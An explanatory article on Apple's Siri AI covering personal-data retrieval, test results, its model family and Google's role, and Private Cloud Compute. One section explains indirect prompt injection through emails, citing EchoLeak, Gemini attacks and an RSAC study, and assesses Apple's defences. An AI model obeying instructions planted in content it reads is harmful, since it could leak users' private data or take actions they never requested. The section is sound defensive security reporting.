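Some people talk to chatbots for hours at a time. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI might display break reminders* mentions reports of "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusional beliefs or their existing mental health problems get worse after long chatbot use.

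In June, Aaron Perris found the text of a "Take a Break Message" in the first developer beta of iOS 27. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI Might Tell You to Take Breaks* (2026), the message gives the length of the conversation in hours, suggests a break and adds that "Siri is not a person". The code didn't appear to set a fixed time limit. 9to5Mac suggested that Apple might combine the length of the conversation with other signals.

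It is unclear whether the released version ever shows this message. Apple had not confirmed the feature when Perris found the text, and may have dropped it since.

ChatGPT already shows reminders during especially long conversations, and users have seen Claude suggest that they rest or drink some water. 9to5Mac describes these as safety measures but cites no evidence that they work. A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time. It seems less likely to help someone who has become attached to a chatbot or built a delusion around it, since that person can dismiss the message and keep talking.

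A company could test this by showing the reminder to a random half of the people who have very long conversations. It would need to follow them for weeks and ask about their sleep and wellbeing, because someone who stops after a reminder may come back an hour later.

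## Answers from personal data and from the screen

Siri AI stores few facts about its users long term, but it can search their messages, mail, photos and files. Apple calls this ability personal context. A related one, onscreen awareness, lets Siri AI use what is on the screen when it answers or acts.

In its announcement, Apple also promises "broad world knowledge". This combines what a language model learned in training, which goes out of date, with current pages from web search. Most chatbots have both, but they can't see the user's mail or screen unless the user shares them.

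| Request | Main source | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the restaurant a friend recommended in a message | Personal context | The search misses the message |
| Translate this menu | The screen | The software misreads the picture |
| Explain how a solar eclipse happens | General knowledge | The model states something false |
| Find out when a musician is coming to town | Web search | The search misses the right page |

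With onscreen awareness, the item is already on the user's screen, so Siri doesn't need to search for it. One of MacRumors' sample requests is "Can you give me directions here?", where "here" has no defined location until the software adds the displayed address to the prompt.

Requests often don't make clear which source Siri should use. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* repeated a question from the original Siri demonstration, "What's happening this weekend around here?" The original Siri had listed nearby public events, while Siri AI showed the writer's calendar and then suggested a show from a marketing email. In WIRED's *Siri AI Hands On* (2026), the reviewer asked what to do that day, and Siri AI brought up unsettled plans with friends from recent messages. Both answers are sensible guesses, but someone looking for public events would have to ask again.

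### How the phone finds one email

An inbox of 20,000 emails, at 300 tokens each, contains about 6 million tokens. Running all of them through a model for every question would be far too slow and expensive, so the software searches first and gives the model only a few matching items. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Apple's engineers refer to a "semantic index" in WWDC Index's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a machine transcript of a developer question session. "Semantic" suggests that the index covers meaning as well as exact words. Apple hasn't explained every step of its search, so the description below shows how systems of this kind generally work, using Apple's example of a hotel confirmation number in an old email.

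1. Before the user asks anything, the phone goes through the mail, messages and photos and builds the index. An entry typically holds an item's words, its date and sender, and a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The user asks, "What's the confirmation number for my hotel in Lisbon?" The software turns this into a search for emails about a hotel booking in Lisbon.
3. The index returns the closest matches, perhaps the hotel's confirmation, a payment receipt and a travel newsletter.
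4. The software adds the text of these emails to the prompt, along with the question.
5. The model finds the number in the confirmation and writes a short answer.

Search software often compares the meaning of a question and an email by using the angle between the lists of numbers that represent them, *a* and *b*. The score is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction. In a simplified example with two numbers per list instead of hundreds, a question at (0.9, 0.4) scores 0.99 against a confirmation at (0.8, 0.5) and 0.59 against a newsletter at (0.2, 0.9). These scores are poor at finding an exact code such as HX4471, which is one reason to add a full-text search, as Siri AI's chat recall reportedly does.

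The model doesn't learn the contents of the inbox in the process. Apple says it does not train its models on users' private data.

### Two bookings for the same trip

The same question is harder to answer if the user booked a Lisbon hotel in March, then booked a cheaper one in April and cancelled the first. The inbox now holds two confirmations that match the question almost equally well. The score doesn't show which booking is still valid, because it measures only how well an email's topic matches the question.

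Choosing the newer email would work in this case, but it would fail if the user had cancelled the April booking instead, or had made it for someone else. The cancellation email would show which booking was cancelled, but it may contain only "Your reservation HX4471 has been cancelled", without mentioning Lisbon or the hotel. A search for Lisbon hotels could easily miss it, so the software would need to take the numbers from both confirmations and search for each one. If it still finds no cancellation, it would do best to list both bookings with their dates and ask which one the user means.

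A wrong answer here would still be a number from a real email. Cult of Mac found that Siri AI cites its sources without being asked, which helps users catch anything the model invented or miscopied. But a user who opens the March confirmation will see the same number Siri gave and nothing to show that the booking is no longer valid.

### What leaves the phone, and which apps take part

The Spotlight index works entirely on the device, but Apple doesn't promise that the indexed emails will stay there. When a request needs a larger model, the phone sends the relevant material to Private Cloud Compute.

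According to the engineers in the WWDC Index transcript, only a tightly restricted program on the phone can gather the user's data and send it. If the server needs more context, the phone supplies it, and this can happen several times. The phone may also ask for permission if the request needs data that Siri hasn't used before. Apple says it keeps work on the device where it can, so a simple hotel question is more likely to stay there than one that requires comparing two bookings.

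The old Siri also sent context to Apple's servers, but Apple's February 2026 list of that context consists mostly of names and labels, such as contacts, reminder lists and installed apps. Siri AI may need to send the text of an email. A web search can also reveal something personal, because finding a pharmacy near the user's hotel requires searching for the hotel's name or at least its neighbourhood.

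Personal context includes other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight. Each app supplies descriptions of its contents, such as notes or bookings, which Siri AI can then search. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*, reported on 7 July that this had started to work in the third test version. Siri AI can't find a booking by searching if it exists only in a travel app that isn't connected. The user may still be able to open the booking and ask about it, since onscreen awareness doesn't depend on Spotlight's index.

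Siri can also pass data to an app. The engineers said that it shares only what the request calls for, so an app that sends a message shouldn't receive the rest of the user's mail.

Klosowski (2026) wrote *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He considers the new Siri, as released, far more powerful and arguably better at finding things on the phone, but "at the cost of deeper access". Users can restrict what Siri may access, but each restriction removes a place where it could find an answer.

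### What the tests found

In June 2026 a writer for Cult of Mac repeated three of Apple's keynote demonstrations with personal data, using the first test version. The shopping list with almost nothing for the chili came from this test. The writer also used Siri AI as their only voice assistant for a week. These were the requests that depended on personal data:

| What the writer wanted | What Siri AI did |
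|---|---|
| To know whether they had preordered a *Doctor Who* book | Found the confirmation email from November |
| What they had offered to cook for a group breakfast | Found their own text in a group chat |
| The casserole recipe they had decided on | Found it |
| A dessert they had made for a party | Named the right dessert, but dated it to six years ago instead of last month |
| Help with a reader's question about failing parts in old computers | Found an email conversation more than a year old and drafted a message |
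| The number of computers in a spreadsheet | Answered 2, when the correct number was 49 |

Siri AI found the right item in five of the six cases. The spreadsheet task differed because counting requires every row and a search may pass on only a few, which may explain the error. But Siri also listed two computers the writer no longer owned, so it may have been reading something other than the spreadsheet.

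Siri AI gave mixed results when it needed information from outside the phone. It found a Phoebe Bridgers concert, distinguished between two presales and set a reminder for the ticket lottery. When asked where Alice Merton was playing, it said she had no upcoming dates in the United States and missed a festival in Germany listed on her website. ChatGPT also answered this incorrectly. In a picture from Instagram, Siri AI mistook a university arena in Athens, Ohio, for an art museum in Athens, Georgia.

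The writer concluded that Siri AI performed as well as Apple's examples in nearly all the tests. That is a fair summary of the demonstrations, but people tend to test a search with things they already know are there. In July, Techlicious asked about past phone calls and completed reminders and got much worse results. Siri AI may be better at finding written messages than at searching logs. When it says there is no record, one may still exist.

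Some early failures may have come from an unfinished index. Apple rebuilt the index for Siri AI, according to MacRumors. WIRED's reviewer waited a little over a week for an iPhone 16 Pro Max to complete it, and the Cult of Mac writer had been using the test version for only a week. Later test versions displayed a progress bar labelled "Optimizing Search and Siri", so users could see why an old email might not turn up yet.

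In another WIRED test, the reviewer photographed a foggy path near the Golden Gate Bridge. Siri AI correctly recognised Monterey cypresses but described a tree tunnel an hour's drive away. An index wouldn't have helped, but the phone's location could have ruled that out. AI Brief's summary of the review, *WIRED tests Siri AI as a real-world phone assistant* (2026), also lists problems with finding photos and drafting messages, though the reviewer was impressed by some of the old pictures Siri found.

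### When an email contains an instruction

Pixel Envy's question about the weekend brought up a marketing email, so a company the writer may barely have known helped shape Siri's answer. Anyone with the user's email address can add text to the inbox that Siri AI searches. If that text contains an instruction and the model follows it, the result is a security problem called prompt injection. Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the instruction comes from an email, web page or document rather than from the user.

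The weakness arises because the user's request and the contents of the email reach the language model in the same prompt, as one sequence of tokens. The model is trained to follow instructions, but nothing in that sequence forces it to follow the user's and ignore the email's. The old Siri could read a message aloud, but the words in the message could not trigger an intent.

If a program can only write a reply, an injected instruction can mislead the user but not do much else. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that the new Siri combines all three. Removing any of them would be hard, because an inbox contains both private mail and text from strangers, and people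 want an assistant that can send messages.

Apple's developer talk *Secure your app* (2026) treats any action with side effects as a risk, not only sending data, because deleting photos or spending money can hurt the user without a leak. An injection may change the details of an action the user requested or make the model choose a different action. Apple (2026) also cites privacy and security in its dispute over EU rules that would affect Siri AI.

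Other companies' assistants have had this problem. Scientific American describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email expose private data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed it before anyone was known to have exploited it. A study quoted in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini assistants, using everyday material such as emails and calendar invitations.

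### Apple's defences

Apple tells developers that indirect prompt injection is an active research problem and that they should aim to reduce the risk. In its talk, Apple presents four defences and says it used some of them in Siri AI.

| Defence | What it does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Asks the user before a risky action | People may approve without reading |
| Unlocking | Stops risky actions from running on a locked phone | Doesn't help once the owner has unlocked it |
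| Redaction | Removes sensitive details before the model sees them | The model can't use those details in a legitimate answer |
| Marking | Labels outside text as untrusted | The model may follow the text anyway |

Redaction is the least suited to personal context. Siri AI can't report a confirmation number that the software has removed from the email.

In the group lab, an Apple engineer said Siri AI uses both confirmations and marking. The written summary in Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) says Apple treats untrusted content "as data, not instructions" and limits what the model can do. The claim about untrusted content is better read as a goal than a guarantee, because Apple's talk describes marking as a defence that works only with some probability.

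Marking that stops most attempts may still fail against someone who keeps trying. If it stopped 99% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 got through would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Apple therefore recommends starting with fixed rules. For example, a program that must ask before every payment will do so no matter how persuasive an email is.

Siri AI decides whether to ask for confirmation by combining an action's built-in risk rating with what is happening on the phone at the time. Each standard action has a rating, which is higher for deleting things or sending data out. Siri AI may therefore ask before an action in one situation and not in another. This reduces interruptions, but the system has to recognise a risky situation. The unlocking rules are stricter, because developers can tighten the default for a standard action but Apple's programming tool rejects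 any attempt to loosen it.

Confirmations also don't protect users from false answers. If a fraudulent email contains a false phone number for the hotel and Siri AI repeats it, the user has no action to confirm. The email doesn't need an injected instruction for this to happen; it only has to match the user's question well enough. Before paying or calling someone based on such an answer, users should open the source and check who sent it.

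### What researchers have tested

The main finding published in 2026 concerns the Apple Intelligence model that ran on the device before Siri AI. Researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, attacked the model with prompt injection and succeeded in 76 of 100 tests. They told Apple in October 2025, according to Fox News. AppleInsider reported that Apple had strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

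The RSAC researchers sent their text to the model through the interfaces that apps use, and Siri AI has newer models and asks for confirmation before risky actions. Their success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an email could mislead Siri AI. It does show that Apple's earlier protections could fail often when someone deliberately tried to defeat them.

In June, Scientific American noted that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real use. Outsiders have been able to test the public version since September, but as of early December 2026 no one appears to have published an independent measurement of how well it resists prompt injection. The effectiveness of Apple's defences in Siri AI is therefore still unknown, and a successful attack could do more harm as Apple lets it take more actions inside apps.

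## The models behind Siri AI and Google's part in them

Siri AI uses the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM 3), a family of five models that Apple describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The RSAC researchers attacked an on-device model from an earlier generation.

| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Main jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | The user's device | 3 billion | Working with text and images |
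| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's more powerful devices | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | Expressive voices and dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's own chips in Private Cloud Compute | Not published | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's own chips in Private Cloud Compute | Not published | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, as part of Private Cloud Compute | Not published | Complex reasoning and using tools over many steps |

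The system orchestrator chooses among these models. Subramanya said the goal was to send each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay, according to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. One request can involve several models. Even when a server model works out the answer, on-device models turn the user's speech into text, interpret what is on the screen and produce the spoken reply.

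### Fitting 20 billion parameters into a phone

Core Advanced has the most unusual design of the five. A phone stores apps and photos in flash storage, which is large but slow. It keeps the data the processor is using in memory, which is much faster but much smaller. A language model normally has to be in memory because the processor rereads the model's parameters to generate each token.

The space a model needs is its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits for each one, divided by eight to give bytes. At an assumed 4 bits per parameter:

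- all 20 billion parameters take 10 GB
- the 4 billion that Core Advanced uses for its hardest jobs take 2 GB
- the 1 billion it uses for its easiest jobs take 0.5 GB

Core Advanced runs on phones with 12 GB of memory, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. Loading the whole model would take 10 GB and leave 2 GB for iOS and every open app, so Apple keeps it in flash storage and loads only the parts a request needs. Other phone makers' models are much smaller. Flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter by 2026, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

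The real figures are probably about half as large. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, measured the model from the outside on a MacBook Pro and found that it takes up 4.95 GB of flash storage, or about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 4 billion parameters would take up 1 GB. Apple had already compressed its previous on-device model to 2 bits per parameter, according to its technical report on that generation, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Apple trains its models with the rounding already in place so that they adapt to it and lose less accuracy. Even at 5 GB, the full model would take up a large part of a phone's memory all day.

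### Why the experts can't change with every token

AFM 3 Core is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. Core Advanced is sparse, and most of its parameters belong to "experts", blocks of the network that the software can use or leave out.

In a standard mixture-of-experts model, a small program called a router picks a few experts in each layer for every token. This works well on a server that has all the experts in memory, but a phone that keeps them in flash storage may have to fetch hundreds of megabytes for each new token.

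In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) tried this on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with an open Qwen model that has about 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. For each token, the model picks eight experts in each of its 40 layers. Each expert takes up about 1.7 MiB, so the phone has to read 540 MiB per token if none of them is in memory. It produced two or three tokens a second in short tests. In one longer test, it read 319 GB of experts in 314 seconds, about 1 GB per second, to write 512 tokens.

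Keeping recently used experts in memory doesn't always help. Shams replayed the phone's choices of experts with different amounts of memory set aside for them. 512 MiB held 303 experts, and when it was full, the software discarded the one that had gone unused the longest. But the model always used at least 312 others before reusing an expert, so the software had always discarded it by then. 576 MiB held 341 experts, and the right one was in memory 39% of the time.

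Core Advanced avoids most of this reading by choosing experts for the whole prompt. A small part of the model processes the request, picks a set of experts and loads them into memory alongside others that are always active. Together they work like an ordinary dense model. The software picks again periodically as the model writes, about every 32 tokens in Simon's tests.

Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long, each new set of experts requires loading 0.5 GB into memory, and the phone reads 1 GB per second. Loading a new set for every token would take 50 seconds in total, while loading one set at the start would take half a second. Loading a set at the start and a new one after every 32 tokens would mean four loads, which would take two seconds. Apple's software may well read faster than the software in Shams's test, but the proportions would be the same.

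The drawback is that one set of experts has to suit a long stretch of text. If a user asks Siri to translate a French recipe and convert the oven temperature, the best experts for the translation may not be the best for the arithmetic. A model that chooses experts for every token can switch mid-sentence, but Core Advanced can't switch until its next selection, so until then it needs one set that can do both.

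Apple also fixes the number of active parameters for each type of task. Dictation and the new voices use 1 billion, so they take up less memory and read less data than harder tasks.

*Millie 2*, published by other researchers in November 2026, describes running a 177-billion-parameter model on phones by changing how the model selects experts and retrieves earlier context. Phone hardware therefore doesn't limit Apple to 20 billion parameters, although a product also has to leave enough memory and battery for everything else the phone does.

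### The research behind the design

Apple based Core Advanced on instruction-following pruning, a method its researchers had developed. Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Engineers usually do this once, so the same parts are missing whatever the user asks. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses which parts to remove based on the prompt.

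Their system adds a second, much smaller language model with about 300 million parameters. It reads the prompt and scores every unit in the main model's feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the parameters. The software keeps only the units with the highest scores. A feed-forward block normally computes FF₂(FF₁(*X*)), where *X* is its input. The pruned block computes FF₂(FF₁(*X*) ⊙ *m*), where *m* is a list with a zero for each omitted unit and ⊙ means multiplying item by item. In the version with 9 billion parameters, each layer keeps 6,656 of its 24,576 units, which reduces the model to 3 billion parameters.

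The researchers trained the two models together. They first cut ordinary text into chunks and used each chunk to choose the units for predicting the next chunk. They then trained the models on several million instructions with example answers.

The table compares the result with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and an unpruned 9-billion-parameter model. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Ordinary 3B | 9B pruned to 3B | Full 9B |
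|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, average of three tests | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| Planning the use of tools | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |

Pruning by prompt closed about 78% of the gap between the small and large models in coding, but only 35% on open-ended instructions. The small model had trained on almost twice as much text, which makes the gains more impressive. The result for planning tool use matters most for an assistant, but it is less certain than it looks, because a version that started from a larger model, with 12 billion parameters, should have done at least as well and scored only 37.5 on the same test.

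Hou and colleagues also found that their pruned model took 5.6 seconds to write four 100-token answers, compared with 28.4 seconds for a mixture-of-experts model with a similar number of active parameters. They ran this test on a graphics processor, not a phone. Writing four answers at once also puts the mixture-of-experts model at a disadvantage, because each answer may need different experts. The test supports Apple's choice but doesn't show how large the difference is on an iPhone.

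The researchers compared the choices for different subjects and found that the early layers used nearly the same units for every prompt. The later layers varied more, and used different units for programming questions than for questions about law. This may be why Core Advanced always keeps a large share of its experts active, since the phone would have to load many of them for any request.

When training on conversations, the researchers chose the units using only the user's first message. That could work badly for an assistant, because a user may ask about football and later set an alarm in the same conversation. Core Advanced can adjust because it picks experts again as it generates a response, though Apple hasn't said whether it also picks them again for each follow-up message.

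Simon's measurements suggest that the design saves memory. Two seconds after a long request, Apple's model and the safety models that check its output were using 2.0 GiB, while an open model of the same class used about 15 GiB. On 20 maths problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the most efficient open model he ran, but it came last in maths among the four models he compared. Twenty problems is a small test, but Apple also advises against using the on-device model for basic maths, code and logical reasoning in its guide for developers.

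AFM 3 Cloud is a mixture-of-experts model. It doesn't need these techniques, because a server can keep every expert in memory. It builds on the design of Apple's 2025 server model, and Apple says its changes to that design made training more stable and improved the model's ability to recall information from long prompts.

### How distillation works

Google's part is harder to determine than the architecture, mainly because distillation can take several forms. In the simplest form, a "teacher" model, usually the larger one, answers many prompts, and a "student" model trains on those answers as if people had written them.

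The student can learn more if it also gets the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "Text Sam that I'm running". The teacher might give "late" a probability of 90%, "behind" 8% and everything else 2%. A written answer would show the student only "late", while the probabilities also show that "behind" is a reasonable alternative.

Training then reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities. A common measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. If training moves the student's probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to 85%, 12% and 3%, the divergence falls from about 0.23 to about 0.01. Hou and colleagues used this measure to train one of their comparison models, with a 12-billion-parameter model as the teacher.

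After training, the student runs without the teacher. A phone running a model distilled from Gemini doesn't contain Gemini or send anything to it, but the model may have learned much of what Gemini can do, along with some of its mistakes.

### Three claims about Google

People describe Google's role in at least three ways: that Siri runs on Gemini, that it runs on a model distilled from Gemini, or that Apple trained its own models with Google's technology. The main evidence is the joint statement of 12 January published by Google (2026), Apple's technical post of 8 June, and Subramanya's remarks the same day.

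| Claim | Joint statement | Apple's post | Subramanya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri runs on Gemini | Some support: Apple's models "will be based on" Gemini | No support: it doesn't mention Gemini | No support: he describes models built for Apple |
| Siri runs on a model distilled from Gemini | Compatible | Compatible | Support for four of the five models |
| Apple trained its models with Google's technology | Support | Support: Apple used Google's TPUs | Support |

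Federighi said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to customers and none of the Gemini app's code, and that Google Search is not the foundation for Siri's answers. People still often claim that Siri runs on Gemini. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI*, for example, describes the assistant as based on Gemini models. The claim is wrong if "Gemini" means the product Google offers its own customers.

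Federighi's denial doesn't cover a model that Google made only for Apple. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) interpreted his remarks that way, reporting that Apple relies on Google models but not on the ones Google itself uses. Apple could have started from Gemini's parameters and trained them further, in which case "a custom version of Gemini" would be a fair description and everything Federighi said would still be true.

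Apple's post leaves this possibility open. Apple says all five models "shared a common initial foundation" but doesn't say who made it. Apple also says it greatly expanded pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. This suggests that Apple built the foundation itself, but further training of a Google model could also count as pre-training.

The evidence for distillation comes mostly from Subramanya's remark about refining Apple's models with Gemini's outputs. He was describing AFM 3 Cloud, the image model and the two on-device models, and said that their training also included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. MacRumors reasonably concluded that Google's contribution was "distillation-based", though that phrase is the site's own. "Refined" suggests that Gemini's outputs were used at a late stage, but Subramanya didn't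 explain how much they contributed. Apple's models may have been trained to copy Gemini's answers or match its output probabilities, or Gemini may have graded their answers.

He gave no such account of Cloud Pro and only compared it with Gemini's frontier models, Google's most capable. The public knows less about Google's part in Cloud Pro than in the other models, though it probably matters most there, because Cloud Pro handles Siri AI's hardest requests and is the closest in quality to Gemini.

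Simon found that Core Advanced splits text into tokens using the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Outsiders can measure this overlap. Apple may have distilled Core Advanced from a Google model, which is easier when the teacher's and student's probabilities refer to the same list of tokens. It may also have started from a Google model. But Google publishes Gemma for anyone to use, so Apple could have adopted the vocabulary without doing either.

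The claim that Apple trained its models with Google's technology is the best supported of the three. Even AppleInsider, which calls the result "pure Apple technology and code", accepts that Apple built the models with Gemini's help. "Pure" is an overstatement, since Apple itself says it built them with Google. Siri AI is best described as running on Apple's models, which Apple trained with Google's help, partly on Gemini's outputs. It is still unknown whether any of them began as a Google model.

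The difference would matter if Apple and Google stopped working together. Models already on people's phones could technically keep working without Google. Apple would have to move Cloud Pro out of Google's data centres and train its next generation of models with a different teacher model or without one. The contract may also limit what Apple can do with the existing models afterwards, but neither company has published it.

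### What Apple pays

The joint statement describes a "multi-year collaboration" and gives no price. The commonly quoted figure of about $1 billion a year comes from Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025), which cited people with knowledge of the matter. It was published on 5 November, when the companies were still finalising the agreement.

That article linked the price to the 1.2-trillion-parameter Google model once planned for iOS 26.4. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 600 GB, so it could only run on servers. Apple hasn't published the size of Cloud Pro, so outsiders can't tell whether it is that model or a replacement. If the plan changed, the price may have changed too.

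The form of payment is also uncertain. The Financial Times reported that the deal was a cloud-computing contract, not a licence for the models, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. Under such a contract, Apple's bill could depend on how much computing it uses, which would make any fixed yearly figure an estimate. Neither company appears to have confirmed a price since.

### How Apple tested the models

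Apple published its evaluations in June. In its main tests, graders working for Apple compared how a new model and its 2025 predecessor answered the same prompt. They judged whether each answer followed the instructions, whether it was true and how well it was presented. For prompts with pictures, they also judged how well the model interpreted the image.

Apple gives the share of prompts on which graders preferred each system. The remaining prompts should be ties, where graders had no preference, and the last column excludes them.

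| Test | Preferred new | Preferred old | Ties | New system's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
| Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

The server model improved far more than the small on-device one. Graders preferred the old Core to the new one on almost a quarter of text prompts, so the update gives some users worse answers even though it is better on average.

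Apple's image results for the new Core and AFM 3 Cloud aren't directly comparable because they treat ties differently. Apple reports that graders preferred Core more than 61% of the time, excluding ties. The figure for AFM 3 Cloud is 37.8% with ties included and 80% without them. Apple doesn't give the number of ties for Core, so graders may have preferred it on most images or seen no difference on most of them.

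Listeners rated the sound of the new voices on a five-point scale. Core Advanced scored 4.15 overall, up from 3.87 for Apple's existing system, and 4.24 on conversational text, up from 3.82. Apple considers even a 0.1 difference highly noticeable.

Graders also scored some answers one at a time. Overall satisfaction was about 36% higher for AFM 3 Cloud than for the 2025 server model, and Cloud Pro scored about 10% higher than AFM 3 Cloud on text. These are relative improvements, and Apple doesn't give the baseline scores, so a 36% improvement could be a rise from 50% to 68% or from 25% to 34%.

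The post doesn't include the number of prompts or graders, or whether the graders knew which model wrote each answer. The missing number of prompts is the smaller problem, because Core's lead on text is 22 points, and the margin of error would be about 5 points with 1,000 independent prompts and about 16 with 100. The lead for AFM 3 Cloud is much larger. If the graders knew which model was new, that could have affected the results more. The prompts tested general abilities, so the results don't show how often Siri AI finds the right email or sends a message to the right person.

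### Why the results don't show how Siri AI compares with rivals

Apple compared its new models only with its own older products. If the older models were weak, the new ones could be much better and still trail competitors' models.

Apple's figures don't show how AFM 3 Cloud compares with a rival's model, because they only compare it with the old server model. Graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to that model about 7.4 times as often as the reverse. If such ratios can be divided, as in chess rating systems, a rival that would beat the old model by 19 to 1 would beat AFM 3 Cloud about 72% of the time. A rival that would beat the old model by only 4 to 1 would lose to AFM 3 Cloud 65% of the time.

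Apple's 2025 report compared its models with open models of similar size, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes that year's on-device model as performing favourably against Gemma-3-4B, a larger model from Google. In June 2026, the only comparison with a competitor was Subramanya's remark about Cloud Pro and Gemini, which included no figures. Independent tests of Siri AI against other assistants are better evidence.

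### The technical report that hasn't appeared

Apple ended its June post by promising a technical report "later this summer", with updated evaluations and benchmarks. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one. The previous year's report came out on 17 July, the month after WWDC, according to Apple (2025). In late October, Simon noted that Apple had not published a model card for Core Advanced either. Developers normally use a model card to describe what a model is and how it performs.

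Because of the delay, the June figures remain Apple's main public evidence about the quality of AFM 3. Apple took those measurements while the models were still in development and wrote that it would keep improving the models during the test period, so the current versions may be better.

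## Privacy when a request leaves the device

When a Siri AI request needs a server model, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), along with any emails or messages the model needs. Apple promises that PCC uses this data only to answer the request and then deletes it. It also promises that nobody else, including Apple's staff, can read the data at any point, and that outside researchers can check this.

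Other services commonly promise much less. Encryption in transit, which almost every website uses, protects data on its way to a company's servers, where the company decrypts it and can read or save it. Some companies add a policy such as "we don't log your chats", but outsiders usually can't check it, and the company may break it by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in June 2024, describes how a load balancer (a machine that spreads traffic among servers) could log thousands of readable requests while engineers are troubleshooting.

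A server has to decrypt a request before a language model can process it, so Apple can't encrypt requests end to end as it does Siri's synced chat history. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC) so that this server can't keep the request or reveal it to anyone.

### Five requirements and the attacks behind them

Apple set five requirements for PCC: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency.

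Stateless computation means that a server keeps no user data after it finishes a request, so someone who later breaks in or brings a court order has no data to obtain. Because deletion can fail, the server also encrypts its storage with a random key and replaces the key at every restart, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

Apple also wanted enforceable guarantees, which depend on technical limits rather than on staff following rules. In PCC, for example, the phone encrypts each request with keys that belong to the servers running the model, so the load balancer, a potential weak point, can't read the data it passes on.

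In an ordinary cloud service, administrators can log in to a live server to fix an outage, and criminals try to steal their passwords to get the same access. The rule against privileged runtime access prevents this. PCC servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and only measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave them.

Non-targetability limits what attackers gain if they take over a server, perhaps by tampering with its hardware. They might want to steer a particular politician's requests to that server, but PCC hides who sent each request, and each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers. As a hypothetical example, if a phone encrypted each request for 40 servers chosen at random from 10,000, one compromised server could decrypt at most 0.4% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose.

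Verifiable transparency protects users from Apple itself, or from someone who has gained control of its systems. Apple promises to publish every production version of its server software. Because a company could publish harmless software for inspection and run something else, phones send data only to servers that can prove they are running a version Apple has publicly listed.

### From the phone to the server and back

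A server uses attestation to prove which software it is running. As it starts up, its security hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if the software does. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that nobody can copy out of the chip. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a transparency log, a public list from which Apple can't remove an entry without being detected.

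Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on iPhones and Macs that sends these requests. Their account and Apple's together give this sequence:

1. The phone shows Apple's identity service that it is allowed to use PCC and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens.
2. The phone gets a list of available servers and checks their attestations.
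3. It encrypts the prompt and any personal data for those servers, and attaches a one-time token.
4. A relay run by another company passes on the request without the phone's IP address.
5. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and forwards the request to a server.
6. The server decrypts the request, runs the model and sends the answer back to the phone. It then deletes the data.

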